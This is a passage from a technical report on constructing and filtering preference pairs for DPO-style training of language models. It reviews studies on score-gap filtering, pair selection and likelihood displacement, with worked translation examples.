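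The strength of the chosen side explains less than it first appears to. Pan and colleagues found large benefits from better chosen responses, whereas Geng and colleagues found that the benefit stopped once the chosen responses reached the trained model's own level. Both could be true if the lower-ranked chosen responses in the first experiment were worse than what Tülu could already write, but Pan and colleagues did not measure that. High-quality chosen responses are not essential for large gains on AlpacaEval 2. Pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B raised Tülu's score from 12.2 to 36.1, while Pan and colleagues' best combination reached 36.5 under slightly different test settings.

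### Choosing the level in practice

A developer who samples from the model being trained can reasonably use the worst output as the rejected one with up to about 20 candidates. With more, it is safer to pair the best of the whole batch with the worst of five random candidates, which requires no extra scoring. The rejected output should still score below the batch average, because rejecting above-average outputs gave clearly worse results in the chat experiments.

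In translation with CPO, a rejected output that scores about 10% below the model's usual XCOMET score is a sensible starting point. That percentage does not carry over to other scorers. A reward model's scores may be negative or have an arbitrary zero, which makes a percentage of the usual score meaningless. The standard deviation of scores among outputs for the same prompt is a better unit for the gap.

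If outside models supply both the chosen and rejected outputs, a weaker model from the same family is a good source of rejected outputs. The model that supplies the chosen outputs should be at least about as strong as the one being trained. Large, expensive models are not always worth their cost for the chosen outputs, and pairing two of them can do harm if both are much stronger than the model being trained.

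Before training, a developer should also read a few dozen of the rejected outputs. If most are complete attempts with recognisable mistakes, a large score gap is not a concern. If many are empty, repetitive or in the wrong language, the developer should choose higher-ranked outputs for the rejected side, even if the scorer ordered every pair correctly.

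## Whether to drop pairs whose scores are close

Once every prompt has a pair, many developers drop the pairs with a small score gap, where label errors are most common. This also removes many good rejected outputs.

### The filters in LLM-jp-4

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, add filters to the pairing mentioned earlier, which takes the best and worst of four responses. They sample the responses from the model after SFT and have gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, rate each one in whole numbers. Most prompts get a helpfulness rating from 1 to 10, while safety prompts get a safety rating from 1 to 5. Each pair must then pass three rules:

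| Rule | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | above 6 | above 3 |
| Score gap | at least 2 | at least 1 |
| Longer answer divided by shorter | at most 1.5 | at most 1.5 |

The next table applies these rules to invented scores.

| Prompt | Rated for | Four scores | Tokens in chosen and rejected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Helpfulness | 9, 8, 8, 6 | 420 and 350 | Kept |
| B | Helpfulness | 9, 9, 9, 8 | 300 and 280 | Dropped, gap of only 1 |
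| C | Helpfulness | 6, 5, 3, 2 | 250 and 240 | Dropped, top score too low |
| D | Helpfulness | 8, 7, 7, 5 | 600 and 310 | Dropped, length ratio of 1.9 |
| E | Safety | 5, 5, 5, 4 | 120 and 100 | Kept |

Prompts B and E have the same gap but different outcomes. With whole-number ratings, a minimum gap of 1 removes only ties, so the safety data keeps its close pairs. The rules also change the mix of prompts, since they tend to drop both easy ones like B, where all four answers are good, and hard ones like C, where none are.

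The length rule limits how much the answers in a pair can differ in length, but not which one is longer, so a dataset in which the chosen answer is always 1.4 times as long would pass. The rule can also remove pairs that contain real errors. In the Bonn example, the full translation has 11 words and the one that leaves out the strike has 7, a ratio of 1.57 by word count. A translation developer who copied this rule would lose many examples of omissions from the rejected side.

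After filtering, Liu and colleagues had 154,561 pairs for their 8-billion-parameter model. They do not report a run without the filters, so their results don't show whether the filters helped.

### The case for dropping close pairs

In the simple model of scorer error used earlier, with three candidates per prompt, dropping every pair with a score gap below 2 would cut the share of wrong labels from 15.5% to about 7%, but it would also discard 42% of the pairs.

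*Less is More* adds the argument that scoring errors shrink the learned rewards towards zero. Suppose one output's true reward is 2 higher than the other's, so that the Bradley-Terry model gives it an 88% chance of winning. If a random error adds 2 to the difference half the time and subtracts 2 the other half, the chance of winning becomes the average of 98% and 50%, which is 74%. A model fitted to such labels would infer a difference of only 1.05. Selecting pairs with large measured gaps pushes the estimates back up, because it favours pairs where the error happened to be positive.

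This argument is weaker than it looks, because shrinking every reward by the same factor doesn't change their order, and a lower $\beta$ in DPO would offset the shrinkage. The experiments are more persuasive. The researchers took three existing preference datasets, rescored both outputs in each pair with a separate reward model, and trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 selected pairs at a time. Some pairs had a negative score gap, meaning that the reward model gave the rejected output the higher score. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4.

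| Pairs used for training | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| 2,000 with the largest gaps | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| 2,000 with gaps near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| 2,000 with the most negative gaps | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Close pairs did worse than random pairs on all three datasets, and pairs with negative gaps did much worse still. Much of the benefit of selecting by gap therefore comes from removing pairs that a second scorer would reverse. A developer who filters with the same scorer that labelled the pairs can't get this benefit, because every gap is then positive or zero.

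The method that *Less is More* recommends, called BeeS, therefore uses two judgments. One comes from a reward model and the other from a small language model that has had some DPO training on the same dataset. BeeS converts each gap to a probability that the label is right and combines the two:

$$P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

If both probabilities are 0.9, the result is 0.99. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, the result is 0.5, so one low probability is enough to move a pair well down the list.

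The most relevant test for best-against-worst pairing used pairs built from the trained model's own samples. In each of three rounds, the standard method trained on pairs from 20,000 prompts, while BeeS kept 5,000 of them. After the third round, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.49% with BeeS and 44.51% without it. For the base version of the model, BeeS was slightly behind after the first round but finished ahead, at 32.31% to 29.03%.

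### Dropping the pairs a model finds hardest

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, also drop about half of the data, but without using scores. They split a dataset in two, train a model on one half with DPO and measure its loss on each pair in the other half. They then swap the halves, repeat the process with three random splits and average the losses. They treat pairs with a high loss as difficult. A loss above 0.69 means a model trained on similar pairs puts the pair in the wrong order.

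Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest part of the data. Keeping half of UltraFeedback had the following effect on AlpacaEval 2 win rates:

| Model and training | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all pairs | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B, easiest half | 27.1 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, all pairs | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, easiest half | 24.9 | 25.3 |

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs are beyond the model's ability, not mislabelled. As evidence, they report that on a smaller dataset, keeping 64% of the pairs worked best for a model with 3 billion parameters, while keeping 81% worked best for one with 14 billion. They also found that reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help.

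That second test can't rule out label errors. If 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would make 70% wrong. Reversing only the labels that contradicted a reward model's scores was a better test, and it raised the length-controlled win rate by less than a point for both models. This suggests that label errors were not the main problem, provided the reward model could detect them.

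It is also unclear how well these gains carry over. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Selective DPO on Llama-3-8B with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The raw win rate rose from 16.77% to 30.43%, but the length-controlled rate fell slightly, from 9.37% to 8.85%. Gao and colleagues note that their method tends to favour longer answers.

### The case for keeping them

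Pang and colleagues agree that DPO does badly on close pairs. When they trained on three samples of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, results fell as the score gap narrowed. But they argue that the chosen output in a close pair is still worth learning from. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the pairs with wide gaps, from widest to narrowest. It then uses SFT on the chosen outputs of the close pairs and ignores the rejected ones.

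The MixDPO paper estimates that about half of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs have a rating gap below 1.0, but the counts in its threshold test put only 18,653 pairs below 1.0 and about half below 1.5. By default, MixDPO uses SFT for pairs with a gap below 0.5, which covers 7,387 pairs, or 12%. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

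| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.73 | 10.19 | 3.9 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37 | 16.77 | 20.4 |
| MixDPO, SFT below 0.5 | 14.42 | 36.65 | 16.6 |
| MixDPO, SFT below 1.0 | 6.48 | 25.47 | not reported |
| MixDPO, SFT below 1.5 | 3.80 | 2.61 | not reported |

With the default threshold, MixDPO gained 5 points over DPO in length-controlled win rate but lost almost 4 on Arena-Hard. With Mistral-7B, it gained 2.5 points in length-controlled win rate and stayed level on Arena-Hard. Dropping the close pairs instead of using them for SFT lowered the length-controlled win rate and left the raw win rate similar.

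The benefit disappeared when SFT covered half the pairs. This may be because UltraFeedback's chosen outputs are not good enough to imitate, since SFT on all of them lowered Llama's length-controlled win rate to 0.27%. A higher threshold might work if the chosen outputs came from a larger set of strong candidates.

Most of the 7,387 pairs may also be exact ties. Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the smallest difference between scores, and for another experiment they found 4,000 pairs with identical ratings. The ratings of a tied pair give no reason to prefer either side, so ignoring the rejected output loses nothing. MixDPO's gains are therefore good evidence for using the chosen side of a tie, but little evidence about the much larger group of pairs with small but real gaps.

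For low-gap pairs, the training settings may matter more than the loss. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier DPO results in which a model trained on low-gap pairs had a win rate of 43% with $\beta=0.1$ but only 33% with $\beta=0.5$. For high-gap pairs, the larger value worked better, with a win rate of 31%. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model themselves using SimPO, a DPO variant with no frozen model and an adjustable target margin. Lowering the target from 6 to 1 raised the win rate for low-gap pairs from 3.2% to 49.5%, while the rate for high-gap pairs stayed between 30% and 32%.

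In both tests, low-gap pairs beat high-gap pairs when each type was used at its best setting. A developer who compares them using settings tuned for high-gap pairs could therefore wrongly conclude that low-gap pairs are useless.

### Three meanings of "close"

Researchers who disagree about close pairs often mean different things by "close". Two outputs can have similar scores, similar likelihoods under a model or similar wording. The table compares the best Bonn translation, "The train to Bonn is cancelled today because of a strike", with three alternatives. The scores and log-probabilities are invented, and the last column counts the word insertions, deletions and replacements between each alternative and the best translation.

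| Alternative translation | Score gap | Difference in log-probability | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train to Bonn is cancelled tomorrow because of a strike. | 30 | 7 | 1 |
| Owing to industrial action, today's Bonn service will not run. | 2 | 15 | 10 |
| The train to Bonn is running late today. | 45 | 0 | 6 |

The version with "tomorrow" changes one word and is badly wrong, so this pair is close in wording but far apart in score. The version with "industrial action" has the same meaning in different wording, so its pair is close only in score. The last alternative has a serious error, but the model assigns it the same probability as the correct translation.

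A minimum score gap of 5 would remove only the "industrial action" pair. That seems right, because training on that pair would mostly teach a preference in phrasing. But removing pairs with similar wording would lose the "tomorrow" pair, which isolates a single error. Near-identical texts do carry a separate risk, which the next section covers.

In real data, responses with close ratings aren't always close in meaning. Pang and colleagues compared rating gaps in UltraFeedback with distances between embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning). Pairs with wider rating gaps tended to have more similar embeddings, the opposite of what they expected. When they replaced the rating gap with embedding distance in MixDPO, the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.42% to 8.75%.

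### Choosing the pairs a model separates least

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, deliberately select pairs that are close in the likelihood sense. They measure each pair with the DPO margin $m$, which they call the implicit reward gap. Since $m$ is zero before preference training, they compute it with an existing chat model and its version from before preference training. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins and use them to train a different model.

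They reason that such pairs carry the most weight in the DPO gradient. On all four datasets they tested, the selected 10% gave a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than a random 10%, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points, about one standard error. Compared with training on the full dataset, the selected 10% ranged from a tie on UltraFeedback to a gain of 2.4 points on Skywork. On Skywork, selecting the pairs and training on them took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on everything.

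This conflicts with *Less is More*, which also selected UltraFeedback pairs by implicit reward gap. Training on its 2,000 pairs with the lowest gaps gave a win rate of 37.02%, far below the 82.86% for random pairs. Gao and colleagues also improved their results by removing the pairs at this end of the scale.

The sign of the margin may be part of the reason. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed margin, not its absolute size, so they first select pairs where their chat model's scores contradict the labels. Some of these will be label errors. In one of their tests, reward models trained on the 5% of a human-labelled dataset with the lowest margins were 62.8% accurate on a standard benchmark, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 70.1% for the full dataset. The smaller sample could also explain the lower accuracy at 5%.

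The model used to select pairs may also matter. In the two studies where low-margin pairs did harm, that model had trained on part of the same dataset, so a pair it got wrong conflicted with the rest of the data. An outside chat model may get a pair wrong only because its own preferences differ. No experiment has tested this explanation, so for now selecting the pairs with the smallest implicit gaps is risky, and a developer who tries it should at least exclude negative margins.

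### Combining score gap and distance

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, combine all three kinds of closeness in one number. The name stands for Distance Calibrated Reward Margin. They assume that a good pair has a large difference in quality and few other differences. For a chosen output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$,

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r)-0.5}{e+p+1}.$$

Here $r$ is the score gap, $e$ is the number of token edits that turn one output into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities in the starting model.

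To apply this to the three pairs above, we put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and count words instead of tokens. For the "tomorrow" pair, DCRM is $0.074/(1+7+1)$, or 0.0083. The "running late" pair gets 0.0158, because its error is larger and both versions are equally likely under the model. The "industrial action" pair gets only 0.0002.

Huang and Goyal trained models on datasets that varied in all three measures. The improvement on AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.59 with average DCRM, 0.43 with the score gap alone, −0.51 with edit distance, and −0.55 with the difference in log-probability.

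From the five responses they already had for each prompt, they then chose the pair with the highest DCRM instead of pairing the best with the worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Source of the responses | Trained model | Best against worst | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model itself | Llama-2-7B | 22.36 | 22.41 |
| The trained model itself | Llama-3.2-1B | 22.80 | 24.77 |
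| Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | 15.49 | 17.42 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 19.43 | 21.73 |

The gain was about 2 points in three cases and zero in the fourth, where the trained model's samples were already similar. Similar wording helps only if there is still a real difference in quality. When Huang and Goyal left the score gap out of the formula for Llama-2-7B, the win rate fell to 14.81%, not far above the 12.57% before training.

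The formula depends on the scale of the scores, because $\sigma(r)$ levels off for large gaps. With a reward model whose gaps are often 5 or more, nearly every pair has a numerator close to 0.5, so the measure just favours pairs with similar texts. The formula also counts edits without adjusting for length, so it tends to favour pairs of short responses. Dividing the score gap by its standard deviation and the edit distance by the average length would reduce both problems, though Huang and Goyal did not test those changes.

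### Setting a threshold with a held-out comparison

A published threshold probably won't carry over to another scorer, so a developer needs to run a small experiment to set one. Every run should exclude tied pairs from the preference loss, but the developer can still use their chosen outputs for SFT if they are good enough.

1. Before building any pairs, set aside two groups of about 400 prompts, one for choosing the threshold and one for a final check.
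2. Sort the pairs by score gap and pick a few candidate thresholds by the share of pairs they keep, such as 75% and 50%.
3. Train a model for each threshold, along with the comparison runs below.
4. Repeat the leading runs with at least one other value of $\beta$, since close and distant pairs can need different settings.
5. Compare the trained models' answers on the first group of prompts, using a judge that played no part in scoring or filtering the pairs.
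6. Check the winner once on the second group.

For a dataset of 40,000 pairs and a threshold at the median gap, the runs would be:

| Run | Pairs trained with DPO | Chosen outputs trained with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 40,000 | none |
| Random half | 20,000 | none |
| Wider half | 20,000 | none |
| Wider half, plus SFT on the rest | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Comparing the wider half with the random half shows whether pairs with wide score gaps are better than the same number of random pairs. The full dataset may still beat both halves, so deciding whether to drop the close pairs also requires comparing the wider half with all pairs. The last run shows whether the close pairs' chosen outputs are still useful.

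In a head-to-head comparison on 400 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a result of 52% is no reason to prefer either model. If two thresholds perform that similarly, the looser one is better for keeping good rejected outputs in the data, while the stricter one saves training time. The developer should also count how many prompts of each type survive the filter, because a threshold can look good on average while removing nearly all the prompts in one language or subject.

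Gao and colleagues suggest using an outside evaluator, such as AlpacaEval 2, to tune the share of pairs to keep. This works, but the benchmark score then overstates the improvement because the developer chose the setting that scored best on it. The second group of prompts avoids this problem.

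## What goes wrong when a good output is pushed down

Score-gap filters keep pairs like the correct Bonn translation and its "tomorrow" version, which differ by one word. Training that makes the rejected sentence less likely can also make the chosen one less likely.

### One word apart

In this example, the chosen output is "The train to Bonn is cancelled today because of a strike", and the rejected output has "tomorrow" in place of "today". The words before that point are identical, so their contributions to the DPO gradient cancel. At the word that differs, training correctly makes "today" more likely and "tomorrow" less likely. The contributions from "because of a strike" do not cancel exactly, because the preceding word is different in each output.

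A language model scores every possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose it gives "because" a probability of 0.9 after "today" in the chosen sentence and 0.6 after "tomorrow" in the rejected one. Suppose also that the two contexts are so alike that training can only change the score of "because" by the same amount in both. Changing the score of a word with probability $p$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes its log-probability by $(1-p)\varepsilon$. Lowering the score by $\varepsilon$ therefore reduces the log-probability of the chosen sentence by $0.1\varepsilon$ and that of the rejected sentence by $0.4\varepsilon$. The gap widens by $0.3\varepsilon$, so the loss falls, even though "because" was the right word in both sentences.

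The next table uses invented log-probabilities to show what this can do to the whole pair.

| Part of the sentence | Chosen, before and after | Rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The train to Bonn is cancelled | −12, −12 | −12, −12 |
| today / tomorrow | −1, −0.8 | −7, −9 |
| because of a strike | −7, −8.5 | −8, −12 |
| Whole sentence | −20, −21.3 | −27, −33 |

With $\beta=0.1$, the margin rises from 0 to $0.1\times(-1.3+6)=0.47$ and the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, even though the correct translation is about a quarter as likely as it was. A real model can treat the two contexts differently, but it uses much the same computation for both.

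### When the chosen output falls

The general condition comes from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs. Let $a$ be the size of the upward push on the chosen output and $b$ the size of the downward push on the rejected one. For very small training steps, the chosen log-probability changes at the rate

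$$a\lVert g_w\rVert^2-b\,\langle g_w,g_l\rangle.$$

The first term is the effect of pushing up the chosen output, and the second is the side effect of pushing down the rejected one. DPO has $a=b$, so the chosen output becomes less likely whenever $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle>\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. In the "because" example, $g_w$ is 0.1 and $g_l$ is 0.4, so the chosen output becomes less likely because the inner product, 0.04, is greater than the squared norm, 0.01.

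Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is usually positive. Training keeps the chosen output from falling and the rejected one from rising if

$$c\,\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_w\rVert}\;\le\;\frac ab\;\le\;\frac1c\,\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_w\rVert}.$$

When $a/b$ is below this range, both outputs become less likely, and when it is above, both become more likely. The range shrinks to a single point as $c$ approaches 1, so very similar outputs are the difficult case. The choice of loss affects only $a/b$. In the hand-worked CPO example, the pushes were 1.055 and 0.055, a ratio of about 19. In line with this, Chen and colleagues found that CPO often reached or passed the top of the range, so both likelihoods rose.

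One remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two pushes so that $a/b$ stays near $\lVert g_l\rVert/\lVert g_w\rVert$, the middle of the range on a log scale. With DPO on Mistral-7B, it raised the average over six benchmarks from 24.26 to 36.44, but the run without it had failed, scoring 22.7%, about chance, on a science test with mostly four-choice questions. SimPO trained normally on the same model, and calibration changed its average only from 36.36 to 36.37. For DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was 0.48. Calibration seems to help mainly when training would otherwise fail.

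### The first demonstrations

In 2024 Pal and others reported that DPO can lower the probability of chosen outputs and suggested that pairs separated by few edits were the cause. They proposed a loss called DPO-Positive, which Pang and colleagues reproduce. In this report's notation it is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(m-\beta\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\log\rho(y_w)\big)\Big).$$

The extra term is zero as long as the chosen output is at least as likely as it was before training. Once its likelihood drops below that level, the term reduces the margin. In the table above, the chosen sentence lost 1.3 in log-probability. With $\lambda=5$, the quantity inside the sigmoid is $0.47-0.65=-0.18$ and the loss is 0.79, which is higher than at the start. Under DPO, the same change lowers the loss.

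NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, published the same year, also found that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses dropped consistently under DPO, even when the chosen responses were high-quality.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the name "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen outputs falls even as the preference loss falls. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to outputs as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

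They demonstrated both kinds with prompts that asked the model to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. After a round of SFT on the chosen words, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the chosen word | Words of different meaning that gained |
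|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", so the displacement was benign. In the other rows, the two words had similar meanings, and some of the probability went to the opposite answer. The effect therefore doesn't require long outputs, large datasets or shared endings.

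Razin and colleagues use the vectors that represent words in a model to explain how training on a pair such as "No" and "Never" can raise the score of "Yes". A word's score is the inner product of its vector with the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves that state in the direction $v_w-v_l$, the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's, so the score of any other word $z$ rises in proportion to $\langle v_z,\,v_w-v_l\rangle$. The vectors for "No" and "Never" both carry a negative meaning, but subtracting one from the other removes much of it, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

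For longer outputs, they derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal states over all positions in the chosen and rejected outputs. Then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

which has the same form as the DPO condition above. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. The higher the CHES score, the more the chosen responses lost, and at the low end they gained. Edit distance, the cause that Pal and others had suggested, did not predict the losses, so nearly identical wording is not a reliable sign of a harmful pair.

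### Pairs of two refusals

Razin and colleagues found a serious case of displacement when they trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they drew two answers from the model and preferred refusals to other answers. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO was usually pushing down a refusal only slightly worse than the preferred one.

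After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on requests in the training set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. This happened even though no training pair ranked a harmful answer above a refusal.

Adding an SFT term prevented the fall in the refusal rate, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the rate more. Keeping up to 15% of pairs also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. Pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers tended to have high scores, so the filter favoured pairs with one of each. A developer might get much of the benefit without computing CHES scores by dropping pairs in which both answers are of the same type, though Razin and colleagues did not test this.

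General chat training often goes well despite displacement, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is usually benign in that setting. It is riskier for refusals because the alternative to a refusal is often a harmful answer. Mathematics may be similar, since few of the possible answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

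Researchers have since seen the fall in other settings. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on test pairs the model had not trained on, so it isn't just a side effect of memorising the training data. *ACPO* (2026) describes it in models that take images as well as text.

### Over-rejection in X-ALMA

Haoran Xu, the first author of the CPO paper, returned to the problem in *X-ALMA* (Xu, Murray and colleagues, 2024), which presents a translation model for 50 languages. He and his colleagues argue that good rejected translations are necessary but lead to over-rejection, because they often differ from the chosen ones by only a few words. They identify over-rejection by a shift in the model's writing style away from that of the chosen translations.

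They built their pairs without a scorer. The rejected output was always the model's own translation after SFT. The chosen output was a human reference or, for widely used languages, sometimes GPT-4o's correction of that translation. They compared several losses on six languages: Chinese, Estonian, Finnish, Georgian, Japanese and Korean. The table shows translation out of English. KTO is a loss that trains on outputs individually labeled good or bad instead of comparing two.

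| Training | BLEU | COMET-22 | XCOMET-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.5 | 90.1 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 53.6 | 51.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 23.5 | 90.2 | 80.0 |
| SimPO | 0.0 | 16.7 | 1.5 |
| SimPO with an SFT term | 23.3 | 89.7 | 78.7 |
| KTO with an SFT term | 26.4 | 90.3 | 80.4 |
| CPO | 22.2 | 90.2 | 79.9 |
| CPO with the adaptive penalty | 27.8 | 90.6 | 81.3 |

Plain DPO and SimPO destroyed the model's ability to translate. Adding an SFT term to either one prevented this and raised the scores far more than any later refinement did.

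CPO is harder to judge because it lost 4.3 BLEU points against SFT while its COMET-22 score rose by 0.1. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches the wording of human translators. Human references also made up much of the chosen side, so the test favours any method that keeps the model near them. The drop in BLEU shows that CPO changed the wording, but it doesn't show that the translations got worse. In the Chinese-to-English examples in *X-ALMA*, most of CPO's changes are harmless and a few introduce errors.

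The similarity of the two translations may not be the only cause. The model could also have learned to avoid its own phrasing, because every rejected output came from it and none of the chosen ones did. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues saw a similar loss of shared wording when they always used human references as the chosen outputs.

Xu, Murray and colleagues support their explanation by comparing translation pairs with chat pairs. The log-probabilities of the two outputs differed by at most 20 in 80% of the translation pairs, and by at most about 300 in 80% of the chat pairs. Some of that contrast must come from length, because differences can add up over more tokens in a longer answer.

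They also argue that a near-zero difference leaves the loss almost constant, which makes the outputs hard to tell apart. That can't be the whole problem, because every DPO pair starts with a margin of zero. They argue more convincingly that with only a few thousand pairs per language, a model can easily overfit to minor differences in wording.

### The adaptive penalty

The loss in the last row of the table is Adaptive-Rejection Preference Optimization, or ARPO. It reduces the push on a rejected output that the model finds about as likely as the chosen one. For each pair, the calculation has four steps:

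1. Divide each output's log-probability by its number of tokens.
2. Take the absolute difference $d$ between the two averages.
3. Compute the rejection weight $\tau=\min(e^{\eta d}-1,\;1)$, where $\eta$ is a setting.
4. Multiply the rejected output's log-probability in the CPO preference term by $\tau$.

The loss for the pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\tau\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

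Xu, Murray and colleagues used $\eta=1.5$. A difference of zero gives a weight of 0, a difference of 0.2 gives 0.35, and the weight reaches its maximum of 1 at a difference of 0.46.

Suppose two ten-token translations have log-probabilities of −20 for the chosen one and −18 for the rejected one. Their per-token averages are −2.0 and −1.8, so $d=0.2$ and $\tau=0.35$. With $\beta=0.1$, CPO's preference term pushes the chosen output up and the rejected one down by 0.055 each. If $\tau$ is treated as a constant, ARPO pushes the chosen one up by 0.080 and the rejected one down by 0.028. In Chen and colleagues' notation, ARPO raises the ratio $a/b$ for pairs with similar likelihoods.

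ARPO bases the penalty on how similar the two translations are in likelihood, not in wording or quality. In the "tomorrow" pair, the log-probabilities differ by 7 over 11 words, or 0.64 per word, which is enough for the full weight. If the same mistake appeared in a 40-word sentence, the difference would be 0.175 per word and the weight only 0.30, though the error would be just as bad. ARPO also penalizes a serious error least when the model assigns it the same likelihood as the correct translation. CRPO, the selection method from Cui and colleagues, is designed to find such errors.

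Even so, ARPO had the best results in the comparison. For translation into English, it was the only method to beat SFT on BLEU (32.2 to 32.1) or XCOMET-XL (78.4 to 77.4). Across all 50 languages, it beat SFT in all 98 directions on COMET-22 and in 95 on XCOMET-XL. The gains are small. For translation out of English, its 0.5-point COMET-22 gain over SFT corresponds to a little under 80% agreement with human judges, by the estimates Xu and colleagues used in the CPO paper.

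### Unlearning a good answer

A rejected output can be worth keeping even if the chosen one stays likely. In *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO needlessly makes models unlearn good answers. If a dataset has only one pair, with scores of 9 and 8 out of 10, the DPO optimum gives all the probability to the first answer and none to the second, although the second is almost as good. DPO also promotes a bad answer that scores 1 if the other answer in its pair scores 0. In the earlier Nemotron-4 report, NVIDIA's developers had also complained of unlearning, and they addressed it with a loss that fits the model's margin to the score gap.

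Zhang and colleagues leave the loss alone and put the score in the prompt. They turn each pair into two:

| Instruction added to the prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a response with a score of 9 | Answer scoring 9 | Answer scoring 8 |
| Generate a response with a score of 8 | Answer scoring 8 | Answer scoring 9 |

A new reward, $-(g-r)^2$, ranks the answers, where $g$ is the requested score and $r$ is the answer's actual score. The answer whose score matches the request is always preferred. After training, the user's prompt always includes a request for the top score, 10.

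Each answer now appears once on each side, so any part of the update that doesn't depend on the requested score cancels at first. The same cancellation affects the middle output in best-middle-worst pairing. The rest of the update teaches the model how an answer scoring 9 differs from one scoring 8, without making either less likely overall.

The gains on chat benchmarks were large. The next table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback.

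| Training data | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-It |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.93 | 49.20 |
| Original pairs | 21.46 | 50.70 |
| Relabelled pairs | 31.17 | 59.27 |
| Relabelled pairs from half the prompts | 29.56 | 53.12 |

The last row uses as many pairs as the original dataset, so more data alone doesn't explain the improvement. The extra instruction doesn't explain it either, because Qwen's ordinary DPO model had a win rate of 24.44 when asked for a score of 10. On six academic benchmarks, relabelling raised the average score of four models by 0.5 to 0.9 points and lowered Mistral-7B's by 0.3.

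The evidence that unlearning was the problem is weaker. On held-out prompts, Zhang and colleagues tracked rejected answers that scored at least 5 out of 10. DPO substantially lowered the log-probability of these answers, and relabelling reduced the drop. But DPO is supposed to make rejected answers less likely, and 5 is a low threshold for high quality. The gains from relabelling could also come from the scores, which plain DPO doesn't use.

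### A limit on how far rejected tokens can fall

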